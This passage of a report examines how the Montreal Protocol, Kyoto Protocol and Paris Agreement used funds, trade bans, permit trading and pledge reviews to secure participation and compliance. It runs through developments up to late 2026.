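In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and set the budget for 2027–2029 at $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that only $360 million of this would be new money and that the other $335 million was carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to the Secretariat's record of a preparatory meeting in July. The Secretariat called the final package adequate. The large unspent balance gives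 that view some support, since it suggests that countries have been slow to use the money they already had. But the new budget covers at most three-fifths of the estimated need.

### The trade ban

Besides making joining cheaper through the Fund, the treaty made staying out more expensive by restricting trade with non-parties. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs or halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-parties. The treaty also provided for a ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but the parties later decided that this was not practical, since customs officers cannot tell by looking at a circuit board which solvent was used to clean it.

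A non-party could avoid the ban by showing that it already met the treaty's limits. The rule therefore targeted countries that kept using the chemicals, whether or not they had signed the treaty.

When an amendment adds chemicals to the treaty, the trade ban applies to that amendment separately. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of trichloroethane, a solvent that the London Amendment of 1990 brought under control. A country that had ratified the original treaty but not this amendment could trade CFCs with the other parties, but not trichloroethane. Each new amendment gives the countries that ratify it more leverage over those that have not.

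### Did money or trade bring in China and India?

The argument that money persuaded China and India to join rests mainly on timing. The treaty had included the trade ban since 1987, and the ban on imports from non-parties took effect before the London meeting, but neither country had joined by then. Both were already preparing estimates of their incremental costs for that meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's minutes of an earlier session. After the parties agreed on the Fund and the other amendments, India's delegate said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new text met many of their concerns and she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate said much the same. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

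The contributors also acted as though money mattered. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. In the amended treaty, the parties acknowledged that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving money and technology.

But the trade threat was growing at the same time. More than 70 states had joined by June 1991, which left fewer trading partners outside the treaty, and the ban on exports to non-parties was due in 1993. That fits the tipping pattern that Wagner found. Indian and Chinese statements about the Fund don't show whether the money or the trade threat persuaded them, because a country that has privately decided it can't stay outside the treaty still has reason to hold out for payment first. The sums were also small. If China and India had received the entire $240 million,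 it would have come to about four cents per person a year.

Lundberg and colleagues found that countries in a regional trade agreement were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to ratify the London Amendment in any given year, and more likely still if the agreement had clauses about the ozone treaty. They think countries ratified sooner to protect their gains from trade. But countries that seek trade agreements may be more willing to join treaties in general, and the ozone clauses first appeared in 1994, too late to have influenced China or India.

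The two countries probably would not have joined when they did without the Fund, because they had made the money a condition of joining and agreed just after it was offered. The trade ban helps explain why such a modest payment was enough, since governments also had to consider what they would lose by refusing. The Fund promised only to cover costs, and one non-party pointed out in London that it was temporary and that the terms for technology transfer were still uncertain.

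### Help for countries that miss their targets

The London meeting also adopted a procedure for countries that fail to comply. An Implementation Committee of parties examines cases in which a country exceeds its limits, fails to report its data or lacks a required licensing system. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights, which would end its access to trade in the chemicals or to money from the Fund. Lundberg and colleagues report that the parties had never suspended any country as of 2022. Cases are routine, however. The parties adopted nine decisions under the procedure at their 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a service that reports on United Nations talks.

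Russia and its neighbours were the procedure's first serious test. In 1990 the Soviet Union held one of the seven developed-country seats on the Fund's executive committee. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and others told the parties that they could not stop using CFCs by 1996, the deadline for developed countries. Their economies had collapsed, but because they were classed as developed countries, they could not get money from the Fund.

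The parties kept the deadline but supported aid for the countries' phase-outs, with conditions that included limits on Russia's exports of the chemicals. The money came largely from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, which gave it only to countries that had ratified the London Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 8th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records a speaker reminding governments of that requirement. Russia closed its CFC production at the end of 2000, about five years late, and foreign donors paid for the closure. The promise of aid seems to have done more to bring Russia back into compliance than any prospect of suspension, which would have left one of the remaining large producers outside the rules.

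### Smuggling and the return of CFC-11

The ten-year delay also led to smuggling. After 1995, companies in rich countries could no longer make CFCs for ordinary use at home, but factories in developing countries still could, and the treaty let rich countries' factories make a limited amount for developing countries' basic needs. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and a high American tax made smuggling more profitable by widening the gap between prices at home and abroad. Smugglers often labeled new CFCs as recycled, because traders could still legally import recycled CFCs, which are chemically the same.

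Estimates of world smuggling in the mid-1990s ran to tens of thousands of tonnes a year, or several per cent of world production before the treaty. Smuggling weakened the ban but did not defeat it. In 1997 the parties agreed to require licences for imports and exports, so that officials in one country could check a shipment against records in another. Illegal trade remains a problem, and at Kigali in 2026 the parties discussed better licensing and measures against it, but could not agree even on voluntary measures.

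A more serious breach came to light in 2018. Scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase, an estimated 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China. Foam makers had gone back to CFC-11, supplied by unlicensed plants, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

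China's government inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. No formal penalty was needed. But the Fund's $150 million could not by itself prevent illegal production, because paying known factories to close does not stop someone else from opening a small one where the chemical is still profitable.

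It also showed the weakness of relying on countries' own figures. The scientists could find the source because monitoring stations were downwind of it. At Kigali the parties considered adding stations in regions with few, particularly in the global South, but they did not agree on how the host countries would operate them.

### Room to spare under the limits

Most countries kept their reported use below the limits, and developing countries on average began cutting before they had to. Lundberg and colleagues studied whether the gap between use and the limits changed when a country signed a regional trade agreement. For 265 agreements, they tracked countries from three years before signing to three years after, comparing their use of each chemical with a yearly target based on the treaty's schedule.

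After a trade agreement without a clause on the ozone treaty, CFC use rose by about 980 tonnes relative to the target and halon use by about 97 tonnes, both weighted by how much damage the chemical does to ozone. Countries on average still complied, but by a smaller margin. With such a clause, halon use showed no such increase and CFC use fell relative to the target. It made no difference whether the clause was enforceable through the trade agreement's dispute procedure. The authors suggest this is because most countries were within their limits anyway.

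The data come from governments, so they would miss production like that in eastern China. They also make the treaty's good compliance record harder to interpret. A country that stays well under its limit may have cut its use early because the Fund paid for new machines, which is a success for the treaty, or its limit may have been loose. The effect of the trade agreements suggests that, for some countries, something other than the limit held down their use in a given year.

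### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and the parties soon set dates for ending those too. Manufacturers then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The most common HFC warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Lundberg and colleagues found that each 1 per cent reduction in a country's permitted HCFC use was associated with a rise of roughly 0.2 per cent in its HFC emissions.

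By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. After seven years of negotiation, the parties agreed in Kigali that October to reduce it, in an amendment that gives different groups of countries different dates. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the schedule:

| Group | Limits begin | Final cut from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
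| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Other developing countries, including India | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The amendment reduces the use of HFCs but does not end it, because some applications, such as fire suppression in aircraft, still lack a fully workable substitute. The Secretariat projects that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Those figures depend on a forecast that, without the amendment, HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050.

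By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, including China, India and the United States, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 that had not include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Algeria. Most of the 176 ratified long before 2033, when the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-parties takes effect. Expecting the ban may have been enough to persuade some of them, but the Fund was also already paying countries, and it has approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 of them.

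The Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. India's group has no limits to meet until 2028, and the deepest cuts for everyone are still to come.

Atmospheric measurements of the gas HFC-23 imply higher emissions than countries report, a gap like the one that revealed the CFC-11 production. HFC-23 is mainly an unwanted by-product of making an HCFC, and per tonne it warms the climate 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). In November 2026 the parties asked their scientists for further analysis and encouraged but did not require governments to share their measurements.

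## Why did the United States reject Kyoto, and what did the other states pay?

By the time of the Kyoto conference in December 1997, ten years after Montreal, Europe had replaced the United States as the side seeking deeper cuts. European governments came to Kyoto offering to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 15 per cent if other rich countries did the same, according to Barrett. The United States, which had once asked for a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, proposed only to stabilise emissions and wanted a ten-year delay.

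The negotiators agreed to targets that together would bring emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent, and Japan and Canada 6 per cent each. Australia, Iceland and Norway were allowed to increase their emissions. Each limit applied to a country's average emissions over the five years from 2008 to 2012, so a single mild winter would not be enough to meet it. AirClim (2025), a Swedish environmental group, contrasts this with the pledges that countries set for themselves under the Paris Agreement, which mostly concern one year. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted no limits at Kyoto.

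### The Senate's two conditions

The United States had all but ruled out joining before the Kyoto conference began. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution asking President Clinton not to sign any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. Sunstein treats the second condition as close to a veto, because developing countries were very unlikely to accept simultaneous limits. They had not done so even for CFCs.

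Clinton's government signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, where ratification requires a two-thirds majority. Vice President Gore said the treaty would have to wait until developing countries took part meaningfully, and Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry it out. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the treaty, and Sunstein quotes him citing the 95–0 vote.

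### What Americans expected to pay

In 1998 Clinton's economic advisers estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $7 billion to $12 billion a year. WEFA, a forecasting company working for industry groups, put the loss at about $300 billion a year by 2010. The advisers assumed that American companies could buy most of the required emissions cuts cheaply abroad, while WEFA assumed that companies would have to make all the cuts at home. Sunstein reports that low estimates like the advisers' were not widely accepted even within the administration.

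The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, in 1990 dollars. These are totals over many decades, unlike the annual forecasts. The cost in their model depended heavily on which countries could trade emission permits.

| Countries that trade permits | Cost to the United States ($ billion) |
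|---|---|
| None | 852 |
| Industrial countries only | 325 |
| All countries | 91 |

Kyoto gave each industrial country one permit for every tonne it was allowed to emit, and let countries buy and sell these permits. Suppose an American power company would have to spend $80 to emit one tonne less, while a Polish steelworks could do it for $10. If the steelworks makes the cut and sells its spare permit to the company for $30, the company saves $50 and the steelworks gains $20. Total emissions are the same as if the company had made the cut itself, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

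Including developing countries in the permit market would have added many cheap emissions cuts, because these countries were still building their power stations and factories, and building an efficient plant costs less than replacing an inefficient one. But a country without an emissions limit has no permits to sell. Full worldwide trading would have required the limits on developing countries that the Senate wanted and that China and India refused at Kyoto, so the $91 billion version of the treaty was never available.

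Even a cost of $91 billion is far more than a benefit of $12 billion. The benefit was small partly because Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since China's and India's emissions would keep growing and the industrial countries had promised only to cut theirs to slightly below 1990 levels. They also expected Americans to suffer less than most people from a warmer climate. They estimated that warming of 2.5°C would cost the United States 0.45 per cent of its national income, compared with 2.83 per cent in western Europe and 4.93 per cent in India, while Russia would gain 0.65 per cent. Their figures imply that each dollar the United States spent on Kyoto would bring it less than four cents in benefits. By EPA's estimate, a dollar spent on the ozone treaty would yield about $170.

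These estimates make Kyoto look worse than its supporters thought it was. They treat it as a complete treaty, although its negotiators intended it as the first of a series with progressively lower limits. They also depend on the assumed likelihood of abrupt climate change, which Sunstein lists among the contentious assumptions. Nordhaus and Boyer allowed for a catastrophe, which they estimated would cost the United States 22.1 per cent of its income. A government that thought a catastrophe more likely than they did might reasonably have paid for a first step that achieved little on its own.

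Sunstein argues that the United States rejected Kyoto because it expected high costs and low benefits, but the Senate voted before anyone knew what the targets would be, which complicates this explanation. Senators already objected that Chinese factories would face no limits while American ones would, and Barrett cites the fear of leakage as one reason the United States stayed out. These explanations are hard to separate, because exempting China both reduced the treaty's benefit and made American industry less competitive. Cost still seems to have mattered a good deal. Limiting China's emissions too would have removed the complaint about fairness, but on Nordhaus and Boyer's figures the treaty would still have been expensive for the United States.

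### Targets that asked for little

In Nordhaus and Boyer's model, the United States bore almost the entire cost of Kyoto, $325 billion of a world total of $338 billion, before counting what eastern Europe would earn by selling permits. A target costs more the further it lies below business-as-usual emissions, and many other parties had targets that were not far below that level or were even above it. Barrett compared the targets with emissions in 2005, three years before the limits took effect. The figures here leave out forests and land use.

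| Country | Target (change from base year, usually 1990) | Actual change by 2005 | Distance above (+) or below (−) target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | −54.7 points |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | −28.7 points |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% | −2.3 points |
| Germany | −21% | −18.4% | +2.6 points |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | +12.9 points |
| United States | −7% | +16.3% | +23.3 points |
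| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | +31.3 points |
| Spain | +15% | +53.3% | +38.3 points |

Russian and Ukrainian industry had collapsed after 1990, but their targets let the two countries emit as much as they had before the collapse. They could therefore sell permits they didn't need. Critics called these surplus permits "hot air", because a country that bought them could emit more without the seller making any cuts. Trading thus reduced the cost of Kyoto both by directing money to the cheapest cuts and by letting buyers avoid some cuts altogether.

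Germany and Britain also benefited from the choice of 1990 as the base year. Germany reunified that year, and much of East Germany's inefficient industry soon closed. British power companies switched from coal to natural gas, largely because gas had become cheaper. Fifteen members of the European Union pooled their targets, so these reductions allowed Spain, Portugal and Greece to increase their emissions. The Union could promise a cut of 8 per cent knowing that Germany and Britain had already made much of it.

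The United States had no such head start. It would have had to cut emissions by a fifth from their 2005 level to meet its target.

After Bush rejected the treaty, the remaining industrial countries could ask for more. Kyoto could take effect only if industrial countries that had produced 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990 ratified it. The United States accounted for 36 per cent, so Russia could now block the treaty alone, and Japan and Canada could block it together. In 2001 Japan and Canada won generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests. Japan's allowance was worth nearly 4 percentage points of its 6 per cent cut. Counting land use also made a large difference for Australia. Its 2005 emissions were 25.6 per cent above the base year without land use, but only 4.5 per cent above with it, which was within its limit of 8 per cent.

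Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force in 2005. In the ten-state example, requiring a minimum number of ratifications protected the states that joined early. But Kyoto's threshold for entry into force was so high, relative to the number of large emitters left, that the last ones to join could bargain for easier terms.

### Paying for cuts in developing countries

The Clean Development Mechanism let governments and companies in countries with targets pay for emissions cuts in developing countries and count them as their own. Suppose an Indian company builds a wind farm that replaces electricity from coal. Inspectors estimate what emissions would have been without it, and a board under the United Nations climate convention issues one credit for each tonne saved. If the wind farm saves 100,000 tonnes a year and credits sell for $15 each, the credits bring in $1.5 million a year.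 A Spanish power company that buys a year's credits can emit another 100,000 tonnes at home.

Like the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, the mechanism was a side payment. The fund covered a project's extra cost, but the mechanism paid the market price of a credit, which could be far above the cost of cutting the emissions. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, an industrial by-product that is still a problem for the ozone treaty's parties. The gas warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earned more than 10,000 credits, at little cost to the factory.

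Each credit lets its buyer emit another tonne, so even a perfect project only moves a cut from one country to another. If a wind farm would have been built anyway, its credits raise world emissions. For every project, inspectors had to estimate what would have happened without the credits, which nobody could observe, and both the buyer and the seller gained from a generous estimate.

The mechanism also gave developing countries a reason not to accept limits. Only countries without targets could host projects, so a country that accepted a target would lose that income.

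### Full compliance at a low cost

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final data for 2008–2012 to check the results for the 36 countries that took part fully. Twenty-seven kept their emissions within their limits, and the other nine complied by obtaining permits or credits. According to the journal publisher's press release, *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), the nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, and they together exceeded their limits by only about 1 per cent of the emissions that Kyoto capped.

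Austria, Denmark and Luxembourg had also missed the targets they set for themselves after the 1988 Toronto conference. They paid nothing for missing those targets, but under Kyoto they had to cover their excess emissions.

In 2008, Barrett and Sunstein both expected several countries to miss their targets. They were wrong, but Barrett had also warned that countries might comply by buying surplus permits, and that world emissions might then not fall at all. Shishlov and colleagues found that the parties together beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Surplus permits contributed 2.2 billion tonnes, and the rules on forests and land contributed 0.4 billion. The parties would still have met their combined target without one of these, but would have missed it without both. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been a further billion tonnes smaller.

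*Kyoto Protocol Countries Achieved Full Compliance with Targets* (Climate Policy, 2016) estimates that compliance cost the European Union less than 0.1 per cent of its national income, or at most about €12 billion a year, and cost Japan an even smaller share. That is between a quarter and a tenth of what many experts had predicted after the 1997 conference. The paper is an editorial by Michael Grubb, the journal's editor, who defends the treaty against claims that it failed.

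The older forecasts, however, generally assumed that the United States would compete for permits, and its withdrawal removed the largest buyer. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a model of Kyoto without the United States, in which industrial countries traded permits but did not use the surplus. In that model, the cost was 0.05 per cent of national income for western Europe and Japan and 0.1 per cent for Canada. Economists who allowed for the American withdrawal had therefore expected low costs, and some thought permits would be worth almost nothing unless Russia and Ukraine held some back to keep the price up.

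The recession that began in 2008 also helped. In 2005 the fifteen western European countries were only 1.5 per cent below their base-year emissions. During the Kyoto period they were about 10 per cent below, according to Climate Home News' *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*. Some of that fall came from climate policy, including the European market for company emissions permits that opened in 2005, and some came from factories producing less during the recession.

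### Canada leaves, and others decline to continue

Shishlov and colleagues' 36 countries do not include Canada, which had the most to lose by staying in the protocol. The government that ratified Kyoto never adopted the policies needed to meet Canada's target, and it forecast that emissions in 2010 would be 45 per cent above that target. The next government abandoned the target. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw, and its environment minister said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounting for 2008–2012.

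Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But it could easily avoid this penalty by leaving the treaty, as Canada did, by refusing a target for the next period, or by negotiating a target loose enough to absorb it. Canada's departure fits Barrett's argument that a treaty cannot punish a state more severely for cheating than for leaving.

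Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the treaty but refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Japan objected that the limits covered too little of the world's emissions without the United States and China. The European Union and several other parties accepted new targets, but states ratified the amendment containing them so slowly that it took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

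Barrett considered whether a trade restriction like Montreal's could have kept the parties in Kyoto. Montreal's covered only a few chemicals and the machines that contained them, but almost every product takes energy to make. Making two identical steel beams in the same country can cause very different emissions if one mill runs on coal power and the other on hydroelectricity. A border tax based on each product's emissions would therefore be hard to calculate. A broad ban on trade with non-parties would be simpler, but Barrett doubted that governments would carry out such a costly threat or that other countries would accept it as legitimate. He recommended separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with enforcement suited to it.

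### Did emissions fall, or move abroad?

Many countries would have stayed within their Kyoto limits even without the treaty, so compliance figures can't show how much it changed emissions. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) tried to measure its effect across 40 countries that produced about four-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide. They compared average emissions in 1997–2000, before most countries ratified, with those in 2004–2007. Emissions per person grew by about 20 per cent in countries without Kyoto limits and 4 per cent in countries with them.

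That comparison may be misleading, since countries that already expected their emissions to fall were probably more willing to accept a limit. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to help predict which countries accepted Kyoto limits. They reasoned that governments that favour international institutions tended to join both, and that court membership has no effect of its own on emissions. They estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, using only the part of Kyoto commitment that court membership and earlier population growth could predict, and allowing for differences in economic growth.

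Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, reached a different result. They compared each major emitter that had a target with a weighted mix of places without one, including individual American states, that had followed a similar path before Kyoto. They found no significant effect for any of these emitters. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method on the industrial countries as a group and found a reduction of about 7 per cent, according to an interview with her in Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a single country, where a warm winter or a closed steelworks can change emissions as much. A modest average reduction seems more likely than none, but there is little support for a large one.

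Aichele and Felbermayr also measured each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by everything its residents consume or invest in, including imported goods. They traced products and their components to the countries where they were made. Kyoto did not reduce footprints, and the ratio of net carbon imports to domestic emissions rose by about 17 percentage points. On these estimates, leakage cancelled the entire cut in domestic emissions.

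When the economists removed China from the data, the estimated increase in carbon imports was still 16 points, but the reduction in domestic emissions shrank to about 5 per cent. China is an obvious alternative explanation because it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports were about to surge when most countries ratified Kyoto the following year.

Their study of trade between pairs of countries, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), suggests a smaller effect. It separates twelve industries and accounts for other changes in each country each year. Countries with Kyoto limits imported about 8 per cent more carbon from countries without them than they otherwise would have. The effect was clear in at least five industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles or wood products.

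An 8 per cent increase in those imports would not normally cancel a 7 per cent cut at home. If a country's imports from places without limits contain a fifth as much carbon as it emits domestically, the increase equals 1.6 per cent of its domestic emissions, or less than a quarter of the saving. Lost exports would add to the leakage, but probably not enough to make up the difference. The trade study is also more convincing than the footprint study, because it compares many pairs of countries within each industry, while the footprint study relies on 40 countries and an indirect way of predicting which ones accepted limits. Leakage is therefore more likely to have offset part of Kyoto's effect than all of it. Both studies end in 2007, a year before the limits applied, so they cover the policies countries adopted in preparation but not the years when countries had to comply.

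## What costs have states accepted under the Paris Agreement?

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each state to make a climate pledge but not to fulfil it. Every five years each government must submit a new pledge, formally called a "nationally determined contribution", and most must report every two years on their emissions and progress. Governments must also pursue policies aimed at meeting their pledges, but they decide how much to promise and break no rule if they try and fall short.

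Negotiators wrote that each new pledge "will" go further than the last, because "shall" would have made it a duty. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed a "shall" in a sentence about rich countries' emissions targets, and the organisers changed it to "should" before the conference adopted the text. A binding target would probably have needed the US Senate's approval. Without one, President Obama could join on his own authority. Shanahan argues in *America's Irreversible Goodbye to Climate Governance*, an opinion piece hostile to the agreement, that American membership therefore depended on a signature the next president could reverse.

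The same freedom suited China and India, which had refused any limits at Kyoto. The agreement took effect in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. When the United States left in January 2026, only Iran, Libya and Yemen had never joined.

In exchange, the negotiators gave up any way to force a state to do more than it wanted. A committee of experts can investigate a missing pledge or report, but it cannot punish anyone. Many states do not even submit their pledges on time. The pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, and UNEP's annual *Emissions Gap Report* of October 2026 counted new pledges from only about two-thirds of countries, according to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

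### A cost each state sets for itself

Joining the Paris Agreement requires little more of a government than writing pledges and reports. The larger cost comes from the policies it chooses to meet its pledge, though it would have adopted some of them anyway.

Opponents of the Paris Agreement have often attributed to it the costs of emissions limits it does not require. When President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, he cited a study by the consultancy NERA to claim that Paris would cost the country close to $3 trillion in lost output by 2040. The consultants had assumed strict limits on American industry that Paris did not require, and had left out the benefits of less warming. Susan Biniaz, formerly the State Department's chief climate lawyer, argued that Trump could lawfully have lowered the American pledge instead of leaving.

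Meeting the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C would have a real but moderate economic cost. In 2022 the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, estimated that a prompt worldwide effort to stay below 2°C would leave global output in 2050 between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. That is less than one ordinary year's growth, and the estimate does not count the damage avoided. States have promised only about half of the cuts needed for 2035.

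### Paying for poorer countries' pledges

Many developing countries make two pledges, a smaller one to carry out alone and a larger one that depends on foreign help. In 2022, for example, Indonesia promised to keep its emissions in 2030 about 32 per cent below business as usual, or 43 per cent below with international support. Indonesia wrote the business-as-usual forecast itself, and a high forecast makes both pledges easier to meet. The larger pledge is in effect an offer to cut more in return for a side payment, but no particular country has to pay.

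Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, which keeps the official count, put the total at $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021 and $116 billion in 2022, so they met the goal two years late. These figures include private investment that public money helped to attract. Most of the public money was loans. Oxfam, the aid charity, estimated that the real value of the help in 2022 was no more than $35 billion.

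In November 2024, at a conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The final decision includes that sum only as an aim for all public and private sources combined. India's delegate rejected the deal moments after the chair declared it adopted.

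The official total for climate finance in 2022 was almost nineteen times what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has budgeted since 1991. But the Fund pays countries the calculated extra cost of meeting a fixed limit. Climate finance has no such formula, and much of it goes to adaptation, such as flood defences, which protects the recipient without reducing emissions. A donor therefore cannot easily tell how much its money has reduced emissions.

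The same lack of precision weakens promises of aid. In 2025 governments agreed to triple adaptation finance by 2035. A year later, at COP31, they could not agree on a baseline for measuring the increase, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Donors there pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, as Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports.

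### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined three months later under President Biden. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice, and the country was still outside the agreement when members of Congress visited the UN climate conference that November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

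Trump is also withdrawing the United States from the 1992 climate convention. The country gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, so it remains a party until 27 February 2027. OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* notes that the United States will be the first country to leave. The country had already stopped funding the convention and failed to submit its emissions data in 2025.

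The second exit could be harder to reverse because only members of the convention can belong to Paris, and a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Shanahan considers rejoining the convention politically unachievable, but the legal scholar Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that a president can generally return to a treaty based on the Senate's original approval. The courts have not settled this. Legal experts cited in Swissinfo's *Five ways Trump’s climate rollback could affect the world* say it is also unclear whether a president can leave the convention without Congress.

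After the United States left the agreement, Switzerland's climate ambassador told Swissinfo that no other country had announced that it would follow, and the remaining members still produced almost 90 per cent of global emissions. Their continued membership offers limited reassurance, because a government that dislikes climate policy gains little by leaving when it can stay in and promise almost nothing.

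### Pledges and emissions at the end of 2026

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost the same as in 2024. UNEP compared the new pledges with the cuts needed to meet two temperature goals. It has concluded that warming will exceed 1.5°C, so the more demanding goal is now to limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
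|---|---|---|
| If states fully carry out the new pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if states fulfil their pledges and continue with similar efforts. If they also reached their long-term net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. A year earlier, UNEP had projected 2.3–2.5°C if states fulfilled their pledges, according to the summary of its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions, and found that pledges submitted in the meantime made a negligible difference, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

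The gap between what states promise and what their policies would achieve appears to have narrowed, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. UNEP attributed the rise to growing electricity demand and a return to coal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

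The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, did little to change this. The Turkish and Australian chairs proposed a political agreement that did not clearly mention reducing fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain and several countries especially exposed to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union for the outcome and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

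Delegates also failed to agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, and Russia and Saudi Arabia objected to a decision on the programme for faster emissions cuts. The conference settled 36 other agenda items, according to its chairs. Separately, around 80 countries supported a goal of supplying 35 per cent of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. Because that goal is voluntary, the countries that objected to stronger language in the formal talks could not block it.

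### Does reviewing pledges make states do more?

The Paris Agreement relies on publicity instead of penalties. Governments publish their pledges, others review them, and fear of embarrassment is supposed to encourage effort. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea before the agreement existed, in an experiment described in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players pledged poker chips to a common pot, and everyone lost heavily if the pot fell short of a threshold they did not know exactly. When players reviewed one another's pledges, they set higher goals and promised more, but their contributions barely rose.

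The players had only a few rounds, and they had no voters, courts or journalists at home to hold them to a promise. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads the think tank Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, told Inside Climate News that repeated targets and open reporting were beginning to work as intended. Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 but by 0.8 per cent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP's projections of warming have also fallen from the 3–3.5°C it projected when governments adopted the agreement. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in this fall.

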